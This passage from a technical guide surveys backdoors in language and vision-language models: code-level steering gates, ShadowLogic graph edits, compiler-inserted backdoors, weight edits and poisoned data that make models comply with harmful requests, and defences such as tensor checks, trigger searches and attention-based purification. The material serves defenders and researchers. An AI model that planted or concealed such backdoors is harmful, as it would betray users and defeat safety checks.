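A leftover vector is also useful evidence. For the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, it would have 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each. That is too small to notice in a file of many gigabytes, but the vector has its own entry in the list of tensors. The team has to check the complete list because some inspection tools show trainable parameters, which, as Briglia and colleagues point out, do not include buffers. PyTorch's state dictionary, which lists what a model saves, includes both buffers and learned weights.

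In the simplified code that Briglia and colleagues published, another buffer holds the trigger's token identifier. An investigator could look up that identifier in the tokenizer's vocabulary to learn the trigger. A team that finds unexplained tensors should therefore keep a copy of the file, even if it decides not to use the model.

A backdoor in the supplied code can store its values outside the weight file, so the absence of leftover tensors in that file does not show that the code is clean. Replacing the supplied code protects against such a backdoor because the supplied code never runs.

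### What happens when tensors do not match

Transformers does not stop for every mismatch. The table shows what it does by default, according to Hugging Face's reference page.

| Mismatch | What Transformers does | A possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: the reference expects a tensor that the file lacks | Warns the user and leaves that part of the model untrained | The user plans to train a new final layer |
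| Unexpected: the file has a tensor that the reference does not use | Warns the user and discards the tensor | The file includes parts for another task |
| Wrong shape | Stops with an error, unless the user has turned on `ignore_mismatched_sizes` | The new task has ten categories and the old one had three |

An unexpected tensor therefore produces only a warning. *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, a forum post by a user of Transformers 5.3.0, shows a report in which the library marked eight tensors from a medical language model as UNEXPECTED and noted that this is "not ok if you expect identical arch". The model loaded anyway and its output looked sensible. The tensors' names suggest that they belonged to prediction layers the user did not need, so the warning was probably harmless.

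A security check should follow that note literally. The team has picked a reference that is supposed to have the same architecture, so it needs to explain every leftover tensor.

Other loading functions are stricter by default. The safetensors library's `load_model` fails if tensors are missing or unexpected, according to Hugging Face. PyTorch's `load_state_dict` ignores mismatched names only if the user sets `strict` to false. In Transformers, a user can turn on `output_loading_info` to get lists of missing and unexpected tensors, and have the program stop if either list has an entry.

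The warnings can also be incomplete. T5, one of the text encoders in newer image generators, is the encoder half of a larger model, and the weight file often still contains the decoder half. Loading only the encoder used to trigger a warning about the decoder's tensors, until an older change to Transformers, Hugging Face's *Do not warn about unexpected decoder weights when loading T5EncoderModel and LongT5EncoderModel*, turned it off. This spares ordinary users a pointless message, but Briglia and colleagues placed their backdoor in T5, among other encoders.

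The team should therefore do the comparison itself, using the tensor names and shapes in the header of each safetensors file. Large models also come with an index that lists every tensor, but the publisher supplies it as a separate file, and it may not match the weights.

Tensor names and shapes in a file may differ from those in the loaded model for legitimate reasons. Transformers 5.0.0 introduced a way to reshape, merge and split tensors during loading, according to Hugging Face. Publishers may also use their own names, which a user can translate with the `key_mapping` setting. A legitimate renaming should account for every tensor in both the file and the model.

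Two architectures can use the same weights in different ways, so matching tensors do not guarantee matching architectures. The team should rerun its benchmarks with the reference implementation. A score far below the published one probably means that the reference is wrong for this model, and the team then needs a better reference rather than a return to the publisher's code.

### When the reference is missing or compromised

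The publisher's code may be the only implementation of a new architecture. In that case, the team can wait until a library it trusts adds the model, review the supplied code by tracing the paths through it, or write its own implementation from the published description.

Writing a definition is a lot of work, but the result is easy to test. Every tensor must fit, and the answers on ordinary inputs must match those of the publisher's version, apart from small rounding differences. A backdoor in the publisher's version would not invalidate this test, because it is inactive on ordinary inputs. But a programmer who copies code without understanding its purpose may copy the backdoor too.

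The same problem can affect a public library. Its version of the code is not fully independent if the publisher's staff contributed it or a volunteer adapted it from the publisher's file. The library's maintainers may have reviewed the code, but the studies of code review give little reason to trust a quick reading.

Attackers can also compromise a genuine reference. In the LiteLLM attack, a user who compared the installed files with the clean source code on GitHub would have seen the difference. The same comparison works for a model definition and takes seconds, but it fails if the attacker has changed both copies.

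This defence also makes the reference a more valuable target. If an attacker added a backdoor to the definition of a popular model in Transformers, it would affect everyone who loaded that model through the library, including users who had refused the publisher's code. Pinning a version that has been public for some time reduces this risk.

Replacing the definition doesn't change the weights, so a backdoor in the weights would remain. A harmful chat template would also remain, unless the team replaces it with one from a trusted source.

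### Packages that contain only a computation graph

Some publishers supply a model only as an exported computation graph, often in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that many programs can read. The file contains both the operations and the weights, so anyone who runs it runs the publisher's operations. It contains no Python code, and users are not asked for permission to run any.

In October 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique for adding a backdoor to such a graph without training the model. HiddenLayer demonstrated it on three well-known models, including two versions of one.

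| Model | What activates the backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, an image classifier | Bright red pixels | The model labels the picture as a tench, a kind of fish |
| ResNet, another version | The model's own answer, "German shepherd" | The answer becomes "pomeranian" |
| YOLO, an object detector often used with video | A person and a cup in the same scene | The model does not report the person |
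| Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft | A chosen phrase | The model gives a fixed answer |

These demonstrations do not measure reliability. HiddenLayer lists 11 pictures for the red-pixel trigger. The altered model labelled all of them correctly without a red square and as a tench with one. HiddenLayer writes that the altered YOLO performs as well as the original, but gives no accuracy figures.

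Even an attack without a secret trigger may barely change a benchmark score, as the German shepherd example shows. The ResNet in that example chooses among 1,000 categories, so in a test with equally many pictures of each, always getting one category wrong would lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The paper *ShadowLogic* describes an attack that is closer to a steering backdoor. A triggered vector in the graphs of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 removed the models' safeguards with a success rate above 60 per cent.

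HiddenLayer also says that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but its report describes no test of this. Childress and colleagues cite ShadowLogic as showing that such a backdoor survives even full retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, but the report describes no retraining either. The red-pixel backdoor could plausibly persist because it changes the model's final answer after the last learned layer. A steering vector acts earlier, so fine-tuning could more easily weaken its effect.

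According to HiddenLayer, a compromised model also stays compromised after conversion to another format. A converter has to reproduce the graph's operations in the new format, including any that an attacker added.

### Comparing a graph with a trusted one

If the model is also available as separate weights, the team should load those into a reference implementation and export its own graph. It can then discard the supplied one. If the team has a good reason to use the supplied graph, such as better speed on a particular chip, it can compare the two graphs.

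Graph viewers such as Netron draw each operation as a box and data flow as lines. HiddenLayer published a comparison of ResNet graphs drawn this way, with the original operations in green and the added ones in red, and the extra branches are easy to see. HiddenLayer's warning about "undetectable backdoors" is therefore too strong for a user who has the original graph.

A vision-language model has too many operations to compare by eye, so software has to match them. The comparison should cover the operations, the connections between them, and all stored numbers, including the weights, because an attacker could add a branch or alter only the weights.

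Export tools can merge, reorder or rename operations, so two untampered graphs of the same model may differ. Using the same version and settings of the publisher's export tool removes much of this variation. If hundreds of differences remain unexplained, the comparison is inconclusive and the team can't call the graph clean.

Childress and colleagues warn that graph comparison often fails when an attacker spreads the backdoor over several layers, because each part looks like a normal operation. This is a serious problem when a reviewer must judge which of many differences are suspicious. It matters much less when the team can reproduce the graph exactly, because every added operation then shows up as a difference, however ordinary it looks.

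Running both graphs on the same questions is a poor substitute for comparing their operations, since the questions may not include the trigger.

### When a compiler adds the backdoor

Before a graph runs on a particular chip, a program called a compiler often translates it into machine instructions. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which the compiler inserts the backdoor during this translation. The model definition, the weights and the graph that the user inspected can all be clean.

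The compiled model is as accurate as before on clean inputs. Its backdoor activates only when the input contains a very specific hidden pattern, which a tester would have almost no chance of guessing. According to Childress and colleagues, detecting the trigger requires reverse-engineering the compiled machine code. They trace the idea to "Reflections on Trusting Trust", in which Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to programs it compiled.

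AI agents have made reverse engineering more practical, but even the best ones in the 2026 tests missed about half of the backdoors. Those tests used ordinary programs, not compiled models.

Prevention is easier than detection here. A team should compile the model itself from a graph it has checked, and choose both the compiler and the graph export tool as carefully as the reference implementation. Childress and colleagues cite scans in which clean models had acquired dormant branches only when exported with tampered software.

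### What model scanners look for

Many model scanners look for unsafe file contents, such as a command that would run during loading. Others inspect the model's operations. A product may do both, so a clean result is hard to interpret unless the report lists the checks the scanner ran.

| | Scanners for unsafe file contents | Scanners for model operations |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Weight files, scripts and other files in the package | The operations in an exported graph and the connections between them |
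| What they can find | Malware, and pickle files that run commands | Branches that resemble a backdoor |
| Examples | Hugging Face's malware scan of every repository | The ONNX and TensorFlow backdoor checks in Protect AI's Guardian |
| What they miss | A backdoor made of ordinary arithmetic | A backdoor in the learned weights, or one that a compiler adds later |

The security company JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists the structures that can form a backdoor in a graph, including hidden layers that activate only under certain conditions, routes that bypass important computations, and paths that depend on a specific input. Palo Alto Networks' explanation of Guardian's ONNX check likewise describes a path that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

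A scanner that flags conditional paths will raise some false alarms, because legitimate models can contain such paths too. It could also miss real backdoors if it searches only for conditional operations. The gate that Briglia and colleagues built, for example, uses ordinary arithmetic and no explicit condition.

Scanner findings can be hard to interpret. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It raised about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per model. These totals cover every kind of problem Guardian looks for, and we cannot tell from them how many findings concerned a model's operations, although one passage in their survey reads as if all of them were possible architectural backdoors.

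A well-known suspected backdoor is in SoccerTwos.onnx, a public file that shares its name with a simulated football game for training AI agents. Guardian labelled the file "Suspicious" and reported an architectural backdoor. When Childress and colleagues wrote their survey in 2025, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the flagged branch. They therefore treat the file as suspicious, and it should not count as a demonstrated attack.

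The branch could be a backdoor or a harmless structure that happens to match the scanner's pattern. Harmless matches are likely among millions of files. If Guardian wrongly flagged only one model version in a thousand, it would raise about 4,500 false alarms.

A team whose model gets such a warning can find the flagged operations in a graph viewer, ask the publisher what they do, and export a new graph from the original weights with a trusted tool. If the new graph also contains the branch, it probably belongs to the architecture or comes from the export tool. If not, somebody may have added the branch, and the team should use the new graph.

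## Backdoors that remain when the code is clean

Running a model with a reference implementation does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Checking the tensors' names and shapes does not reveal one either, because an attacker can change a tensor's values without changing its name or shape.

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, showed that weights can store the same kind of triggered shift that Briglia and colleagues put in code, so the model definition needs no extra operation. When the trigger appears, the altered weights push the hidden state in the direction of a steering vector for compliance, and a model that normally declines harmful requests answers them.

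On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, an altered version of Meta's Llama-3-8B gave harmful help 53.5 per cent of the time with the trigger and 2.3 per cent without it. The original model's rate with the trigger was 1.0 per cent. On three ordinary benchmarks, the altered model kept an average of 98.6 per cent of the original's scores. Yin and colleagues then tried three defences, two that screen the input and one that adds a safety reminder to the prompt. These cut the altered model's rate with the trigger to between 10.6 and 14.5 per cent, which is still at least ten times the original model's rate.

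All the models in these tests are text-only. The language model inside a vision-language model works in much the same way, so a similar change to its weights would probably work too. Nobody has shown how reliable that change would be when an image also affects the hidden state.

### Poisoned training data

Most research on weight backdoors in vision-language models uses poisoned training data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark that compares 12 such attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier relative of Qwen3-VL. It covers five kinds of backdoor, which make the model:

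- refuse to answer;
- add the attacker's text to a normal answer;
- comply with harmful requests;
- call one thing by another's name;
- describe a picture of the attacker's choice instead of the user's.

In the main experiments, only about 1 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. The table shows how often several triggers then made the model refuse.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
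|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 99.9% |
| Small patch in the picture | 0% | 5.2% |
| Second image blended into the whole picture | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Text and patch together | 100% | 100% |
| Patch alone, in a model trained on text and patch together | 0% | 0% |

Text triggers were far more reliable than small patches. When the training examples contained both, the models learned to respond to the text and mostly ignored the patch. Text triggers worked less well for making a model call one thing by another's name, with success rates between 18 and 78 per cent. Patches can still work, and in a further experiment with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, a patch caused refusals more than 99 per cent of the time.

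A backdoored model can also look safer than the original on an ordinary safety test. The original LLaVA complied with 35.6 per cent of the benchmark's harmful requests. After training with a text trigger for harmful compliance, it complied with none of them when the trigger was absent and nearly all of them when it was present.

*BackdoorVLM* acknowledges that it does not yet provide a good way to test defences. The evidence on defences comes from separate studies that use different attacks and data, so the defences' success rates are hard to compare.

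### Changes in the part that joins image and text

An attacker can create a backdoor by changing only a tiny part of the model. In *ProjLens* (2026), researchers retrained only LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector, the small network that converts image features for the language model. The projector has about 21 million weights, or 0.3 per cent of the model's total. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, four backdoors had success rates between 82 and 98 per cent. Two attempts with smaller triggers failed.

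Three of the four backdoored models scored within 2.4 percentage points of the original on two standard benchmarks. The fourth, which complied with harmful requests, fell from 80.2 to 62.5 per cent on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. A team that reran POPE would have noticed something was wrong with this model.

The researchers then subtracted the original projector's weights from the backdoored ones and looked for signs of the backdoor in the difference. They found no neurons that responded only to triggered pictures, unlike in the traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues examined in 2017. They also used singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weight changes into components and ranks them by size. The largest component accounted for only about 20 per cent of the change in three of the four models and less than half in the fourth,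 whereas a backdoor might be expected to show up as one dominant component.

Removing a few of the largest components nevertheless undid some of the backdoors. In the model with a refusal backdoor, removing two components raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 6.0 to 70.5 per cent, slightly above its accuracy on clean pictures. In the model that complied with harmful requests, removing one component raised the share of harmless answers from 28.9 to 86.9 per cent. Removing components had much less effect on the two backdoors that altered picture descriptions. With the backdoor that added the attacker's text, the caption score rose from 0.37 to 0.42 at best, compared with 0.92 on clean pictures.

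This repair requires the original projector, and a team that has the original can use that instead. The repair is worth trying only if the team wants to keep something the retrained projector has learned. Even then, the team may not know whether the repair has worked, because the researchers measured its success with the trigger, which a defender usually lacks.

### Inspecting attention to image regions

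Some defences look for a backdoor's effects while the model is running. In a language model, attention determines how much information each token takes from the others. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an image trigger draws attention away from the user's question and towards the part of the image that contains the trigger.

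Their defence, CleanSight, measures this in several middle layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which distribute attention separately. For each head, CleanSight divides the attention on the picture by the attention on the question. It then compares these ratios with their averages on a small set of clean examples:

*distance = √ Σ ((ratio − clean average) / clean standard deviation)²*

Suppose there were only two heads, each with an average ratio of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean examples. An input with ratios of 0.9 and 0.8 would be four and three standard deviations above average, which gives a distance of √(16 + 9) = 5. If that is greater than the distance for, say, 99 per cent of the clean examples, CleanSight flags the input and makes the later layers ignore the image regions that received unusually high attention.

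*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar defence that groups image regions by how much attention they receive and erases the most suspicious group from every picture, including clean ones. The table gives results for both defences against small patches. The last column is accuracy on clean pictures, except for Flickr30k, where it is a caption score.

| Defence and model | Test set | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean score, before and after |
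|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSight, Qwen3-VL-8B | VQAv2 | 100% → 0% | 79.7 → 79.7 |
| CleanSight, Qwen3-VL-32B | VQAv2 | 100% → 0% | 86.3 → 85.3 |
| PurMM, LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 99.6% → 0.8% | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| PurMM, InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.5% → 8.5% | 97.9 → 90.3 |
| PurMM, InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 93.1% → 31.5% | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| PurMM, InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 85.5% → 27.3% | 47.8 → 46.2 |

PurMM worked well on LLaVA, but more than a quarter of the attacks on InternVL still succeeded in two of the three tests. CleanSight's results are more consistent, but the two teams tested their defences on different backdoored models, so the table does not show that CleanSight is better.

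According to the supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, CleanSight's false-positive rate on LLaVA ranged from 0 to 8 per cent. A false positive does fairly little harm here, since the model still answers and loses only part of the image. The researchers also tested attackers who knew about CleanSight and trained their backdoors to avoid it, and at most 7.4 per cent of those attacks succeeded.

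Both studies tested only triggers in the image. If the trigger is a word in the question, no image region has to attract unusual attention, and erasing parts of the image would leave the word in place. These defences therefore offer little assurance against text triggers, which *BackdoorVLM* found the easiest to implant. Yin and colleagues also use text triggers, as do Briglia and colleagues. Detectors that examine hidden states directly may be better suited to backdoors of this kind.

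### A backdoor that appears only after customisation

A team may test a downloaded model, find nothing wrong and then adapt it to its own task. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that becomes active only after this adaptation. They used image classifiers that a user customises by visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to add to every picture. With the border, a classifier trained on 1,000 categories can sort pictures into the user's own categories.

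The backdoor needs both the user's border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, customised for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's target class 98.66 per cent of the time. In a clean model customised the same way, it did so 12.44 per cent of the time, close to the one in ten expected by chance. Before customisation, the trigger produced the target class 0.10 per cent of the time in both the backdoored and clean models.

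One result in the test before customisation looks wrong. The paper reports the same error rate on triggered pictures, 24.16 per cent, for the clean and the backdoored ResNet50. But the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72.0 per cent, an error rate of 28.0 per cent, and adding a white square should not make a classifier more accurate. The backdoor may well be inactive before customisation, but somebody should repeat this measurement.

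Yang, Wen and colleagues consider the model's ordinary performance well preserved, although its accuracy was four percentage points below the clean ResNet50's 76.2 per cent. Such a drop from the published score of a well-known model is a good reason to check where the file came from. After customisation, the backdoored model was 91.0 per cent accurate and the clean one 51.6 per cent, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures. Most users would be pleased with this result and would not suspect the model.

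Six published defences did poorly. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six backdoored models as clean. A third, MNTD, caught the models based on the largest classifier but missed most of the others. A fourth suppressed the backdoor but left the model too inaccurate to use.

The attack is limited because the attacker has to guess roughly what the user will do with the model. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and then customised the model for CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79 per cent of the time, but accuracy on clean pictures was only 11.5 per cent, so any user would have rejected the model. The experiments covered only image classifiers. Yang, Wen and colleagues expect the method to work on CLIP's image encoder too, but have not tried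 it.

A team that customises a model should repeat its security tests on the finished system, because a clean result from before customisation is weak evidence against a backdoor of this kind.

### What the proof of undetectable backdoors implies

Better tests will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors. They consider classifiers with two possible answers. An honest trainer produces a model *h*. A dishonest trainer produces a model *g* and a secret key, which can turn any input into a very similar one that receives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* flags both kinds of model almost equally often:

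*| Pr[D(g) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] | is negligible*

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one divided by every such power. The assumptions depend on what the tester can see.

| What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
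| The weights, architecture and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard |
| The weights, architecture and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Finding a hidden pattern in certain random data is hard |

The result in the first row relies on digital signatures. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Even a tester who can read the whole model cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's. The theorem therefore rules out detection by querying the model, but a tester who inspects the model might see the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

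The other two results are stronger because they also rule out detection by inspection, but they apply to much simpler networks, in which the trainer hides the backdoor in the random numbers that make up the first layer. A vision-language model has dozens of layers, and training repeatedly changes its initially random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden this way could survive further training.

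If one-way functions exist, no test based only on a model's answers can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, though many backdoors may still be easy to find. The paper's statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad. A vendor could truthfully claim that its scanner finds most known attacks, but should not promise that a model that passes has no backdoor.

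Fine-tuning does not always weaken weight backdoors, despite the usual advice. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training by gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network has one more layer, so it would not fit a reference implementation of the original architecture.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who use only poisoned data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The proof covers attackers who convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises it equally well. In experiments on four language models, a rule based on a simple secret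 became easier to reconstruct as it became easier to install, while a cryptographically hard rule could be neither installed nor reconstructed.

This is more useful after an attack than before, because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and a team that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who, like Yin and colleagues, edit the weights directly.

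### Comparing weights with an official release

A team that can show nobody has changed the weights does not have to recognise a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker will leave the main parts of a public model alone, because a defender can easily compare them with the official release. This assumption is reasonable only if the defender makes the comparison.

The quickest way to check whether the weights have been altered is to compute a checksum, or digital fingerprint, of each weight file and compare it with the original publisher's. The team has to get the official checksum from the publisher, since an attacker who supplies the file can also supply a matching checksum. If the checksums differ, the team should download the official weights and compare the tensors one by one.

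| Result | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The files are identical | Nobody has changed the weights since the official release | A backdoor in the official release |
| The files differ but every tensor is identical | The weights are the same, and only the packaging differs | A backdoor in the official release |
| Only the parts that the publisher says it retrained differ | The other parts are official | A backdoor in the retrained parts |
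| Other parts differ too | The publisher's description is wrong or incomplete | A backdoor, an honest mistake or an undisclosed conversion |

Publishers often offer compressed versions of a model that store each weight with fewer bits. This conversion can change almost every weight even when nobody has tampered with the model. To check a compressed version, the team can apply the same conversion to the official weights and compare the results. If the conversion is reproducible, the two sets of weights should match exactly. A rough match is much weaker evidence, because a small edit could be hard to distinguish from rounding differences.

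Comparing a fine-tuned model with the official release shows how much of it the team still has to take on trust. If a publisher says it retrained only LLaVA's projector, and everything else matches the official release, then 99.7 per cent of the weights are accounted for. The remaining 0.3 per cent can still contain a backdoor. *ProjLens* produced working backdoors in the projector alone, and the overall pattern of weight changes did not reveal them.

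The team can remove this uncertainty by replacing the retrained part with one it trains itself, starting from the official weights and using data it trusts. For a projector, this takes far less compute than training the whole model. If the model has no earlier official release, or if the team distrusts the official publisher, it has no trusted weights to compare against.

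## Searching for the trigger before deployment

A team without trusted code or weights to compare a package against can still search for the trigger by running the model on inputs that ordinary tests leave out.

### What a benchmark leaves out

If one ordinary question in 10,000 contains the trigger, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of not containing it. The team would need about 30,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once, and one odd answer among 30,000 would not show up in the score.

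Poisoned training can change a model's scores on clean inputs, but usually not in a way that would worry anyone. In *BackdoorVLM*, poisoning lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on a question-answering benchmark from 76.7 to about 75.2. The model's caption score rose from 106 to about 126, probably because the training data included captions from the same photograph collection. A team that saw both scores might well conclude the model had improved.

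*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) reports a more useful sign in about 800 backdoored language models. Their average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the accuracy of clean models trained on similar data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the difference reached 10 points. Accuracy fell in models with backdoors that suppressed refusal and rose in models with backdoors that made answers negative. But a team can notice such a change only if it has a similar clean model for comparison, and a steering backdoor in the code has no such side effects.

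### Trying every token

Briglia and colleagues used single tokens as triggers, so a team could find one by adding each token in the vocabulary in turn to an ordinary question. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model may have up to about 150,000 tokens. At 20 tests a second, trying them all takes about 2.1 hours. If the trigger is two tokens in a particular order, there are 22.5 billion candidates, and the search takes about 36 years. A thousand machines could finish it in 13 days, but they would need more than 5,000 years for three tokens.

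The team should take the vocabulary size from the model's own tokenizer, because sizes vary widely between models. Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens for Flan-T5-small, which belongs to the same family as the T5 encoders in image generators. Searching a vocabulary of that size takes 25 minutes for single tokens and about 17 months for pairs.

These times assume one question per token. Hughes and colleagues used about 150 questions, and asking that many for each of 150,000 tokens would take 13 days on one machine. It is quicker to test every token once and repeat the test only for those that changed the answer. The team should also give the model the token identifiers directly, because typing a token as text can produce a different identifier.

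Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of search in 28 combinations of model and backdoor. They ranked the planted trigger against about 24,000 other tokens by how often each produced the hidden behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 cases and in the top three in 17. Automated searches that gradually adjust a string to make it more effective never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests without any backdoor.

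A trigger can rank first and still be impossible to identify. This happened with a model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, because 97 per cent of random tokens also made it label harmful requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, and a team would have good reason to reject it even if it had no backdoor.

The researchers had some advantages over a real team. They included the trigger among the candidates, which a team can match by searching the whole vocabulary. They also put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. This probably matters little, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt has minimal effect, and the gate in the code accepts the trigger anywhere. The researchers also knew which behaviour to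 look for, which is the hardest advantage to match.

### Comparing hidden states instead of answers

A team that watches only for refusals will miss a backdoor that promotes a car brand. Even a team that reads every answer may miss it, because the trigger might not change the answer unless the picture shows a car. If the picture shows a kitchen and the question is how many chairs there are, the model may answer "four" with or without the trigger, even though the code adds the steering vector to the hidden state when the trigger is present.

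With a reference implementation, the team can run the same input through both versions and subtract the hidden states. In the earlier two-number example, the trigger gives (4, 2) in the supplied version and (1, 2) in the reference, a difference of (3, 0). Without the trigger, the difference is zero apart from rounding. This comparison works with any picture and requires no guess about the attacker's aim. It is also faster than reading answers, because the model doesn't have to write any. If no token produces a difference, the supplied code has no gate that responds to a single token in the text, although it could have one that needs two.

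A team with a reference implementation should run it and discard the supplied code. Comparing the two is most useful for a team that has already used the supplied code and wants to know what it did and which users' questions it affected.

Hidden states can reveal weight backdoors too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of their hidden states separated triggered text from other text almost perfectly. But the researchers chose those features using known triggers, so a team without the trigger could not simply repeat the method.

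### Choosing a baseline without a reference

The simplest baseline is the same model's hidden states on the same question without the candidate token. Any added word changes the hidden states somewhat, so the team has to look for tokens that change them unusually much. The direction of the change also helps identify a trigger, because the backdoor adds the same vector whatever the question, while an ordinary word's effect depends more on context. A token is therefore worth investigating if it shifts the hidden states of unrelated questions by nearly the same vector, starting at a particular layer. Briglia and colleagues did not test such a search, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

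Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a baseline from another public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its hidden states resemble those of the suspect model. If none of these prompts activates the backdoor, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of prompts and score how far apart they are:

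*score = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two hidden states)*

Triggered prompts scored unusually high in all eight backdoored language models tested. Prompts with related meanings often did too, so a team could use them to find the trigger. For example, one backdoor activated when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal.

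There is no such clue if the gate matches one exact token. The team would then have to search every token, using the matched model as the baseline. A trigger as common as "image" would appear in the 10,000 training prompts, so the clean model would learn to imitate the backdoor and the difference would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only text models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the team can use the public model as the baseline. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's and translates the main directions of change into ranked lists of words. The paper's best method put a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests, all on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. A real team would not know which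 word to look for and would have to judge the whole list.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods, designed to find the trigger, ranked it as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. The method had detected that the phrase was in the model's training data, which does not prove that there is a backdoor. Every method in the study also failed against some of the backdoors or attempts to hide them. A steering backdoor in the code leaves the learned weights unchanged, so comparing weights cannot reveal it.

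### Look-alike letters

A token search has to include tokens from other alphabets. The trigger in the image generators was a Cyrillic "о", which has a different character number in Unicode from the Latin "o", so the tokenizer gives the two letters different identifiers.

Many programs clean up text with Unicode's compatibility normalisation, which replaces variant forms of a character with the standard form. For example, it turns the full-width "Ａ" used in East Asian text into an ordinary "A". It does not turn a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin "o", because Unicode does not define either as a variant of the other. If a team relies on this step, a trigger made by swapping these letters will reach the model unchanged.

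A check for words that mix scripts can flag the trigger, because the altered "of" has one Cyrillic and one Latin letter. English text almost never contains such a word by accident. The check does not flag a word written entirely in Cyrillic, even if it looks like an English word.

These precautions cause more problems for people who write in several languages. In Russian, "о" is a common letter and also a word meaning "about". A filter that replaced it with the Latin letter everywhere would damage almost every Russian sentence and probably make the model's answers worse. Checking for mixed scripts does less harm because ordinary Russian words pass, but some legitimate words mix scripts. The Japanese word for T-shirt, "Tシャツ", begins with a Latin letter, and "μm", the symbol for a micrometre, which would appear constantly in a service that describes microscope pictures, combines a Greek letter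 with a Latin one.

A team can reduce these false alarms by flagging only words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, and by asking the user to confirm the text instead of rejecting it. Some Russian speakers would still have to confirm their text regularly, because they attach Russian endings to brand names written in Latin letters. The team should also run its benchmarks in every language the service supports.

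### Recovering longer triggers

There are too many phrases of three or more tokens to try them all, so Li and colleagues build up a phrase one token at a time, starting from promising single tokens. Their method applies to models that choose among fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and needs a few clean examples of each answer.

The main difficulty is that many ordinary words also push the model towards an answer. Li and colleagues poisoned a film-review classifier so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made it call negative reviews positive. When they ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th. They therefore added a penalty for tokens that change the hidden state in the direction of ordinary positive reviews:

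*J = M + 50 × C*

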